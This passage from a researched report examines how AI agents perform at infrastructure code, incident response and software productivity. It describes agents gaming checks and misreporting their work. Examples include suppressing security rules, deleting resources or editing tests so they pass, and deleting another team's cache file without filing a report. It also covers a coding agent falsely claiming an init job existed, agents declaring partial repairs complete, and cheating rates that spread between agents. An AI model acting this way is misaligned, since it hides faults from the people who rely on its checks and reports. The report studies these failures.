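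A 50% success rate is far too low for changes to production. If the simple formula held, an agent that completed 27-hour tasks half the time would complete tasks of about nine hours 80% of the time, and would reach 99% only on tasks of about 23 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The 23-minute figure is only a rough illustration of how much shorter tasks must be when a failure would do serious damage.

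### Repairs that break something else

An agent that fixes one fault in a configuration may introduce another. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, looked for this in 5,968 repair histories. In each history, a model wrote a configuration for a task from the Terraform benchmark IaC-Eval, then rewrote it up to five times using the errors that `terraform validate` and Checkov reported. Agyekum and Santos tracked 30 of Checkov's security checks across the versions and counted a security regression each time a check passed in one version and failed in the next.

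At least one regression appeared in 13.8% of the histories by an inclusive count and in 3.3% by a strict count. The counts differ because Checkov applies each check to every relevant resource, so the same check can pass and fail in one file. The inclusive count records a regression if a check passed for some resource before and fails for some resource afterwards, while the strict count requires the check to have only passes before and only failures afterwards.

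Take a file with two storage buckets and a check that tests whether buckets are encrypted:

| Encrypted before the repair | Encrypted after the repair | Inclusive count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buckets | Neither bucket | Regression | Regression |
| Both buckets | One bucket | Regression | No regression |
| One bucket | The same bucket | Regression | No regression |

Agyekum and Santos defend 3.3% as the conservative figure and call most of the other regressions measurement artefacts. That is fair where nothing changed, but the strict count also misses real losses of security, such as when one of two buckets loses its encryption. They acknowledge this and advise people who run live systems to investigate everything the inclusive count flags. The true rate probably lies between the two figures.

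Both percentages also understate the risk of a single repair. Many histories ended early or contained versions that Checkov couldn't read, so only 4,440 repair steps had results from both before and after the repair. Of these steps, 24.8% caused a regression by the inclusive count and 5.2% by the strict count.

Regressions tended to follow big rewrites. The model changed an average of 140 lines in repairs that caused a regression, compared with 54 in other repairs. It had added or removed whole resources in 79% of the inclusive cases and 68% of the strict ones, according to an automatic classifier whose results nobody checked by hand. For example, a model might respond to an invalid argument by splitting one security group into two and leaving a restriction out of both. Networking checks made up 43% of the strict regressions and encryption checks 22%.

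Earlier studies of repair loops didn't show this decline because, as Agyekum and Santos point out, they reported the best result so far, which can never fall. If three successive versions pass 70%, 85% and 80% of the checks, the best-so-far scores are 70%, 85% and 85%. In their data, the best-so-far score rose from 73% to 83%, while the actual average slipped from 83.4% after the fourth repair to 82.6% after the fifth. The drop is small, and some of it may be due to which histories were still running by then.

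A best-so-far score is reasonable for a tool that saves every version and delivers the best one, but an agent that stops when it runs out of retries delivers its last version, which may not be the best. Even the actual pass rate can rise despite a serious regression, for example when a repair fixes two minor findings but opens the database to the internet. Detecting such regressions requires tracking each check separately.

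Models later repaired 37% of the inclusive regressions, usually in the next round. But in 28.5% of the histories, at least one check repeatedly switched between passing and failing, most often a check on access permissions, as if the model were alternating between versions that each met some of the requirements. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after three repairs, by which point the pass rate had almost peaked. They also suggest, but haven't tested, telling the model which checks it was passing before, since an ordinary error report doesn't separate new failures from old ones.

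The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, which are about two years old, and each set-up ran once. Newer models may preserve existing settings better. But Checkov could find every regression in this study. An agent that is only trying to make a deployment work, with no security scanner in its loop, would get no message about the lost encryption.

### Errors that no check looks for

Whether feedback catches an error depends on whether the check tests for it. In Chauhan's test of security repairs, all of the models' repairs had valid syntax, so a loop that checked only syntax would have accepted them all. But when the models had one attempt, only 32–50% of the repairs removed the fault without adding another.

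gyorgy (2026), in *Agentic loops don't fix lying agents*, describes three bugs that coding agents wrote into tsdevstack, a framework that generates infrastructure for Google Cloud, AWS and Azure. The first concerned databases on AWS. Each service needed its own database and user, which Terraform can create directly on Google Cloud but not, in this set-up, on AWS. The agent wrote a comment stating that an "init job" would create them during deployment, but it never wrote the job. The files passed validation and the database server deployed normally. The services then failed to connect, because their databases didn't exist.

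When the developer pointed this out, the agent copied the approach from Google Cloud and passed each service's password to Terraform as a variable. No AWS resource used the variable, so Terraform still created no users. This version also passed validation but failed in a real deployment.

The third bug was in the agent's code for directing web traffic on Azure. The code should have set up a route for every web application in a project, but it used only the first one in the list. The test project had just one application, so the deployment succeeded and real traffic reached the application. Anyone who used the framework for two applications would have found the second one unreachable.

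Here d varied from bug to bug, although it looks like a fixed number in the formula. Validation could not have found any of the three bugs. Deployment found two, but deploying the same test project again would never have found the third, whichever agent was used and however many times it retried. The developer fixed the test by adding another application, which made it possible for deployment to find that kind of mistake. The developer picked these bugs from a record of serious failures, so they show what can happen but not how often.

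Letting the agent write the missing test would be risky. If it assumes that a project has one application when it writes the code, it may well assume the same when it writes the test. Other requirements are hard for anyone to test before release. A deployment in a sandbox account won't show that a certificate expires in a year with nothing to renew it, or that the database can't handle the traffic on the busiest day of the year.

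A full deployment of tsdevstack also takes about 20 minutes, so the developer lets agents run fast comparison tests constantly and uses real deployments only to check what those tests can't.

### Passing a check without doing the job

In the examples so far, the agent tried to do the work but missed something. Agents can also pass a check by taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent".

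Agents can take shortcuts because a check measures only a stand-in for what the user wants. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program scores. If a shortcut passes the program's checks, it earns the same reward as a real solution, and training makes the agent more likely to use it again.

An agent doing infrastructure work can pass a check in many ways without fixing the problem. To clear a Checkov finding, it can add a comment to the file telling Checkov to skip the rule. It can also delete the resource that breaks the rule, such as a publicly accessible database. In a file with several resources, Chauhan's test would have counted that deletion as a successful repair, because it required valid syntax, no sign of the original finding and no new findings. If the agent can edit the health check, it can make the check report success without connecting to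 anything. The developer of tsdevstack has seen agents change a test's expected result or delete the part that failed.

In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The rates for Claude and Grok in this table come from InternetUA's news report on the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

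| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario close to everyday infrastructure work, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a shared store of files that speeds up software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, yet a check on free disk space would have passed.

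The differences between models are large enough to matter when a team chooses one, but the rates don't predict how often an agent will cheat on a given company's infrastructure. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a low average can hide a task on which the model is unreliable. Because Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, outsiders also can't judge how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

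Instructions and examples also affect how often agents cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six leading models, with about 20,000 agents in total. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see other agents' work. Many people give a coding agent much the same instruction when they tell it to keep going until the tests pass.

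Vaid's agents also copied each other. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent cheating, and 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. If infrastructure agents behave the same way, an agent that sees a skipped security rule in a shared repository could skip the rule too.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects users' public complaints about AI agents. Of the 3,607 reports, 217 are labelled "reward hacking" and 45 "test tampering". A language model assigned the labels and nobody has verified the events, so the collection confirms that users complain of this behaviour but can't show how common it is.

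Cheating is worse than an ordinary failed retry because it hides an error that a check had detected. The agent in the earlier example, with 90% detection, had an 81% chance of completing 40 steps. If it faked the repair of one in ten detected errors, its effective detection rate would fall to 81% and its chance of success to 67%, while the checks would still nearly always pass. More retries can make this worse, since each failed attempt is another opportunity to cheat.

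A team can block the crudest shortcuts by keeping the tests where the agent can't edit them, but this wouldn't have saved the file in the build cache. Even for its own well-specified tasks, METR supplements automatic scoring with other checks. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and people read the flagged runs before it publishes a time horizon.

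## Agents that diagnose and repair running systems

Incident response is the work of diagnosing and repairing a live system when it breaks. It is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping online services running. An agent that writes Terraform can discard a bad draft, but an agent responding to an incident has to find the fault while customers are using the system, and every repair it tries changes that system.

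The agent gets most of its evidence from logs, metrics and traces. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run. Metrics are measurements over time, such as memory use. A trace records the path of one request through every service that handled it.

### The loop on a live system

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, give the example of a payment service whose new release keeps objects in a cache with no size limit. As memory fills up, the service keeps pausing to free some, and payments slow down. The checkout page retries its slow calls, which adds traffic and slows everything further. Eventually an alert reports that checkout is too slow. An agent could then work like this:

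1. It reads the alert and checks the metrics to see when the slowdown began.
2. It opens traces of slow requests and finds that most of the time goes on calls to the payment service.
3. It sees that the service's memory use has climbed since the latest release, and guesses that the release is the cause.
4. It tests the guess by comparing memory use on servers running the old and new versions.
5. It rolls back the release, or proposes this to an engineer.
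6. It watches until checkout is fast again and the backlog of requests has cleared.

Recent changes are a sensible place to look for the cause of an incident. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs caused 39.5% of serious incidents.

The first four steps are diagnosis and need only read access. The fifth is repair, which needs write access. A company can grant read access alone, and most research systems cannot make changes. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 of them and found that 14 only gave advice, six could investigate by themselves but not change anything, and two could make changes within tight limits.

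Restarting the payment service would also have cleared the alert, because a restart empties the memory, but the cache would then have filled up again. An agent that checks only whether the alert has gone can't tell a restart from a real repair. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, point out that a script that keeps restarting things could "solve" eight of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier set of tests, without fixing the fault.

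### Noise and competing causes

Clark and colleagues built 90 problems on Kubernetes, widely used software that runs applications in small units called pods and restarts those that crash. They ran each problem with and without noise, meaning small disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a crashed pod or a few dropped requests. The agents were Claude Code, Codex and Stratus, a research agent built for SRE. In each cell, the first figure is without noise and the second is with it:

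| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

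Noise made every agent worse at diagnosis. All of them tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it was unrelated to the harmless disturbance the agent was investigating. Clark and colleagues consider repair more robust to noise than diagnosis. This is true of three of the four set-ups, but Stratus with Sonnet dropped 17 percentage points on repair.

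Faults with more than one cause were harder still. In one problem, a service waited only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retried up to 30 times. This did no harm until a brief shortage of processing power slowed the replies. Every request then timed out, and the retries kept the system overloaded after the shortage ended. Agents usually found the retry settings or the shortage, but none connected the two in this group of problems.

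Agents also looked for faults in the wrong layer. When Clark and colleagues made a disk return occasional read errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run, and neither suggested examining the disk. In runs without noise, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of faults on problems taken from older benchmarks, but 28.2% on the 13 problems unlike those. With noise, its score on the 13 rose to 48.7%, which is hard to explain except by chance, so the exact size of the gap between the two sets of problems is uncertain.

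Real incidents can also overlap. When Tian and colleagues ran several faults at once, 39% to 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one fault.

### Repair without a correct diagnosis

An agent can repair a fault that it has misunderstood. In Clark and colleagues' tests without noise, Claude Code repaired the fault in 84% of runs with a correct diagnosis and 54% of runs with a wrong one. Sometimes it recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy, and in other runs it noticed that the failure persisted, revised its theory and tried again. Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Retrying in this way is the closed loop described in earlier sections, but here each failed attempt happens on a running system.

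The gap between repair and diagnosis looks much wider on AIOpsLab, a benchmark that scores them in separate tasks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AOI* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 76.9% of repair tasks there but only 15.4% of root-cause tasks. They conclude that the model is good at recognising standard remedies and poor at working out causes. But there were only 13 tasks of each kind, so the model succeeded on ten repairs and two diagnoses. Clark and colleagues criticise AIOpsLab for marking a diagnosis wrong unless it matches a fixed label, even when the agent has described the fault correctly. When they had a language model grade diagnoses against a checklist instead, they found a much smaller gap.

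Yang, Chen and colleagues also tested separating the two kinds of access. One agent plans the investigation but has no direct access to the system. A second runs read-only commands, and a third makes changes using only commands from an approved list. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the system solved 58.1% of AIOpsLab's 86 tasks, compared with 43.0% for Stratus and 14.7% for a simple agent. They credit the separation, which let the system explore without causing damage. But the system also compresses long logs and keeps a memory of earlier findings, and they didn't test the separation alone. The result still shows that an agent can do well under such limits.

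### The main benchmarks and their newest scores

Researchers at Microsoft and several universities introduced AIOpsLab in 2024. It deploys an application, injects a fault and gives the agent a short list of permitted commands to detect, locate, explain or repair the fault (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2024). The better of two early agents scored 59.3%, according to the team's 2025 slides. Agents did worse on IBM's ITBench, resolving 11.4% of its site reliability engineering (SRE) scenarios (Jha and colleagues, 2025).

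Scores have risen a lot since then, but the newer benchmarks test different things:

| Benchmark | Size | What the agent works on | Best diagnosis score | Best repair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 86 tasks | Live demonstration applications | 38.5% of root causes (GPT-4o-mini in Yang, Chen and colleagues' system) | 76.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| ITBench-AA | 59 tasks | Recorded snapshots of incidents | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Not tested |
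| SREGym | 90 problems | Live applications, with optional noise | 72.6% (Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6) | 78.5% (Stratus, Sonnet 4.6) |
| Incident-Arena | 20 tasks | Live applications with continuing traffic | Not scored | 64.3% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| SRE-Marathon | About 60 faults per run | Live applications with overlapping faults | 49.1% of faults located (Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5) | 2.4% (a fixed set of rules) |

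ITBench-AA is a diagnosis-only version of ITBench in which the agent searches a recorded incident and lists the components that caused it. Under the scoring rules in Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), an agent that misses any true cause gets zero, and one that finds them all loses credit for each wrong component it lists. If an incident has one cause, naming it along with one wrong component earns half a point. This penalises agents that keep searching and report everything suspicious. At the launch in May 2026, GPT-5.5 took 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns and scored 30%. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads on Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page.

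Recorded incidents are easy to reuse and identical for every agent. *Cloud-OpsBench*, another benchmark that uses them, has 754 cases covering 57 kinds of fault. But an agent can't test a theory by changing a recorded system, and nobody can check whether its repair would have worked.

### Repairs that do not last

In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested repairs more strictly than most studies. They broke an online shop, a business-management system and a Slack-like chat service, and gave each agent an hour to make the repair while simulated users kept using the system. After the agent declared the repair complete, they measured speed and errors under new traffic for three minutes, then restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair held. They also failed any agent that lost protected data or changed settings outside its task.

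GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 64.3% on its best setting, though the margin of error is wide with three attempts per task. The test predates GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Longer reasoning helped little. Across the eight models with five comparable reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per attempt more than doubled.

Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of attempts they carried out every step of the reference solution, so finding the right action wasn't the main difficulty. Only 59% of the attempts that included every step passed. About half of the failures among them occurred because the service hadn't recovered, for example because a backlog was still draining or duplicate records left by the fault remained. Nearly all the other failures were on a safety check, often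 because the agent had fixed a setting and then changed it again. One common mistake was to raise a limit on database connections to a safe level and then keep raising it past the maximum.

On the same task, agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action had a pass rate 20 points higher, on average, than those that took at least five minutes. Fu and colleagues take this as a reason to leave a working repair alone, but agents may also have kept working longer on attempts that were already going badly. Agents were poor at judging when they had finished. When they carried out only part of the solution to a problem with several faults, they declared the work complete 92% of the time and passed 2.5% of the time.

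Few of these benchmarks include human engineers. Fu and colleagues cite one that does, DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of problems on live databases, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

Tian and colleagues tested agents on a continuous stream of faults. They injected about 60 faults over an hour, with around six active at a time, and woke the agent every two minutes without telling it when a fault began. The best system scored 41.3 out of 100 for grouping alerts, locating faults and repairing them, and almost all its points came from the first two tasks. No system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second overall, with 33.5.

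That last figure probably understates how well agents perform. Tian and colleagues removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, although the median successful repair took seven minutes or more. They also used cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and introduced more faults per hour than would normally occur. When a run had only five faults, one agent handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test.

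But slow trial and error is a weakness. In one run, Claude Code identified a service that was running a bad version, but it tried two configuration changes that didn't help and a patch that the system rejected before it rolled the service back, too late to count. Failed attempts can also hurt customers. With Kimi K2.5, five of the nine agents left users with up to 50% more slow or failed requests than if nobody had acted. These are averages of only three runs, and with the other model only one agent made things worse, by less than 1%.

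### Why the interface matters

What an agent notices depends partly on how it reaches the cloud. Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues built four prototype agents and had them manage virtual machines on Azure. One wrote Python using Azure's code library, one typed commands, one wrote Terraform, and one clicked through the web console. Each cell shows the success rate and the average number of steps:

| Interface | Creating machines | Updating them | Monitoring them |
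|---|---|---|---|
| Code library | 67%, 4.5 steps | 67%, 2 steps | 80%, 1.25 steps |
| Command line | 100%, 1.6 steps | 67%, 3 steps | 80%, 1 step |
| Terraform | 100%, 2 steps | 33%, 5 steps | 40%, 2.5 steps |
| Web console | 33%, 46 steps | 67%, 20 steps | 100%, 2.75 steps |

An agent can create three machines with one short program, but in the console it has to click through many pages, and any click can go wrong. An agent needs to know what already exists before it can make updates. The console displays a machine's current settings, while the command-line and library agents had to query them. The Terraform agent's state file should have given it an advantage, but it was too long for the model to read in full.

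Terraform was a poor fit for monitoring because it describes what should exist, not how a machine is running. When asked for live information, the agent made up commands. Azure's dashboards display much of that information, including some that the other interfaces lack.

Project Vera's *The quest for AI Agents as DevOps* (2026), by the same team, concludes that agents did best where the interface showed the system's state and errors clearly. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The post contrasts the console's 67% score on update tasks with Terraform's 33%, but the command line and code library also scored 67%. There were only three such tasks, so one could account for the difference. Current models can also read much longer files than these early prototypes could.

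A current coding agent with a shell can use more than one interface, for example by querying metrics from the command line and then editing the Terraform. Specialized tools still make a difference, mainly to cost. Stratus has its own tools for reading metrics and traces. In Clark and colleagues' tests without noise, Claude Code used 1.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as Stratus with the same model, but it diagnosed more faults. Much less is known about agents in web consoles, and *GUIOpsBench* (2026) describes routine console work as largely untested.

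### Time saved in real incidents

Several companies now sell agents for incident response, including AWS (DevOps Agent), Microsoft (Azure SRE Agent) and the monitoring company Datadog (Bits AI SRE). Buyers mostly want to know how much sooner their systems will be working again, which benchmarks can't show. Codex took an average of about three minutes to diagnose the problems set by Clark and colleagues and six minutes to repair them, but no engineers attempted the same problems for comparison.

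Vendors can test their agents on real past incidents. Datadog collected incidents from hundreds of its own teams, labelled them with the cause that the engineers had found, and uses a language model to judge whether the agent reaches the same conclusion. These incidents are more realistic than injected faults, but this is still the vendor's own test, and it measures whether the diagnosis was right without measuring the time saved.

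Zhao and colleagues rank evidence by what it can establish. Benchmarks rank lowest, followed by replays of past incidents, like Datadog's, and then use in a real company, which shows that people use the agent but not that incidents end sooner. The highest grade requires a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm. Neither of the two audited systems that could make changes had reached that grade. One had been evaluated in a user study and the other in tests on live demonstration systems. The audit left out claims that appeared only in marketing, so it neither supports nor contradicts those claims.

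Such claims depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose an outage lasts 60 minutes, and engineers spend 40 of them finding the cause. If an agent finds it in five, diagnosis takes 88% less time, but the outage is only 58% shorter. If the engineers then spend ten minutes checking the agent's answer, the outage is 42% shorter, though a vendor could still truthfully quote the 88% figure.

Comparing repair times before and after a company installs an agent can also mislead, because the company often improves its alerts and logs at the same time. Randomly assigning incidents to engineers with and without the agent would be fairer. The company would also need to count how often each fault came back, because an agent that restarted a payment service every few hours without fixing the fault would still have short repair times.

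## What studies of productivity have measured

Most research on AI and productivity concerns ordinary programming, and there is much less evidence about infrastructure work. One trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, while other studies found that programmers who used AI produced two or three times as much. These findings conflict less than they appear to because the studies measured different things. Some timed individual tasks, some counted code, some followed changes through to release, and others asked people how much AI helped them.

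### Time per task

METR (2026) has run two randomised trials with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 16 developers believed AI had saved them time, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

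The second trial began in August 2025, when more developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

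Both of the later intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with no saving. METR still believes the true savings are larger than measured, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that gain most from AI. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. (METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.) Among those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they weren't willing to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

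Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Nine take five hours each without AI and four and a half with it, and the tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 42.5, a saving of 35%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Unfinished tasks may have had a similar effect. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the completed tasks would make work without AI look faster than it is. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to report how long each task had taken. METR concludes that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. Neither trial covers the much stronger models of late 2026.

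METR has also tried to estimate time savings from records of past work, which doesn't require anyone to give up AI. It collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. METR used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work without AI, then compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, depending on the person.

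METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the productivity gain, because the staff wouldn't have done some of the tasks without AI and also did other work that AI didn't speed up. In METR's example, somebody who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The person with the largest savings averaged more than two main agents at a time. METR assigned and timed tasks one by one in its trials, so the trials probably missed some of the benefit of running several agents at once.

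### Code produced

Studies that count code can cover far more people than METR's trials, but the developers in them usually chose whether to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and merging it adds the change to that code.

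The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. A public target gives developers a reason to inflate the count, for example by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests. Bug fixes grew faster than new features, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or with new ones in code that AI had written.

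It is also uncertain how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. They estimated that AI had raised output by about 46% by April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, so it could have come from better models and automatic reviewers or from something unrelated to AI. They therefore place the effect between about 1.5-fold and 2.09-fold.

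Even the lower figure depends on the method. Two other methods, which compared developers only with colleagues who hadn't yet adopted AI, put the average gain at about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows as people use AI more. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, though this may partly be because productive developers use more AI.

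Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the increase was only 12%, which could have been due to chance. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company set no limit on this spending, and He and colleagues consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

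The count of pull requests also missed a large change in how the company reviewed code:

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review that includes a person's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automatic review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change stayed roughly flat, which suggests that quality didn't drop sharply. But reverts are a limited measure, because developers revert only the mistakes that somebody notices and that can be undone that way, and the count doesn't measure how many outages customers had.

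### From code to releases

Users benefit from software only after it is released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of software development for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They distinguished three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task unattended.

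Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. The gain reached 140% with interactive agents added and 180% with autonomous agents as well. But it shrank at each stage towards release:

| Measure | After adopting all three generations, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
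| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These figures also come from developers who chose to adopt the tools. People may start using an agent because they are about to begin a busy project, which would make the agent look more effective than it is. To reduce this problem, Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They relied partly on internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells the coding assistant Copilot, but the small gain in releases they found does little to promote Copilot.

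The number of new apps grew on the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores but changed little on SourceForge, a software download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four platforms. The extra apps may have been worse, or users may have needed longer to find them. This evidence covers only public software, and companies never release most of the infrastructure code they write.

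CircleCI sells continuous integration, a service that automatically builds and tests code when a developer changes it. Its data separates work on feature branches, where developers prepare changes, from work on the main branch, which holds the version a team releases. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in the company's newsletter, Confident Commit (2026), reports on 22 million runs of customers' workflows in August 2026. Since the first quarter, the number of feature-branch workflows active on a typical day had grown by 40%, compared with 17% for the main branch. The median main-branch workflow ran about 1.7 times a day, the same as in the second quarter.

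CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) found that the median team's activity had risen by 15% in a year on feature branches but fallen by 7% on the main branch. CircleCI (2026) also reports that the share of main-branch runs that succeeded rose from 70.8% in the first quarter of 2026 to 76.7% in the second.

CircleCI sells testing and integration tools, so it has an interest in concluding that testing and integration hold teams back. Its claim that the top 5% of teams have overcome the problem is also doubtful. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that this group's automated runs averaged six seconds in the annual report, which is too short for most useful tests. Bowley still considers the general finding about integration credible, and it is consistent with Demirer and colleagues' results from different data.

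Google Cloud's research group DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) relies on surveys instead of logs. In June and July 2025, it surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals about their teams' work for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). DORA found that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but also more instability. It measures throughput by how often a team deploys, how long a change takes to reach production, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. It measures instability by how often a deployment needs immediate repair and how many deployments are unplanned responses to an incident.

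In 2024, DORA linked AI to worse throughput and stability. Its lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. He may be right, but the 2025 survey can't show that stability will improve too. It also can't establish that AI caused either change, since teams that adopt AI may differ in other ways. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI models and cloud services, so it has little reason to invent a finding that links AI to instability.

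DORA published a report on the financial return from AI in May 2026. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), it describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months, followed by a rise. A company that judges a new tool after a few weeks may therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

### How review, testing and deployment absorb the gains

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a "weak-link" model, in which output depends heavily on whichever stage has the least capacity. Faster coding produces more changes, but somebody still has to review, test and release them. The model's main parameter, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra output from one stage can make up for a shortage of human work at the next. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low.

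To see what this implies, take one stage that combines written code with human work such as reviewing. Suppose, for illustration, that the two count equally and both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 gives the formula:

```
output = [0.5 × code^(−3) + 0.5 × human work^(−3)]^(−1/3)
```

If AI multiplies the amount of code by 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by no more than 26%. But if the team also doubles its capacity for human work, output rises to about 2.3 times its original level. A team that already writes code quickly therefore gains much more from faster review than from a faster coding agent.

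At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company kept up mainly by having software do more of the reviewing. Even so, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

Part of the delay may come from extra discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human-written code. At their company, He and colleagues found no extra rounds but about 9% more comments on each AI-written pull request. Reviewers there seem to have needed more explanation without asking for more changes.

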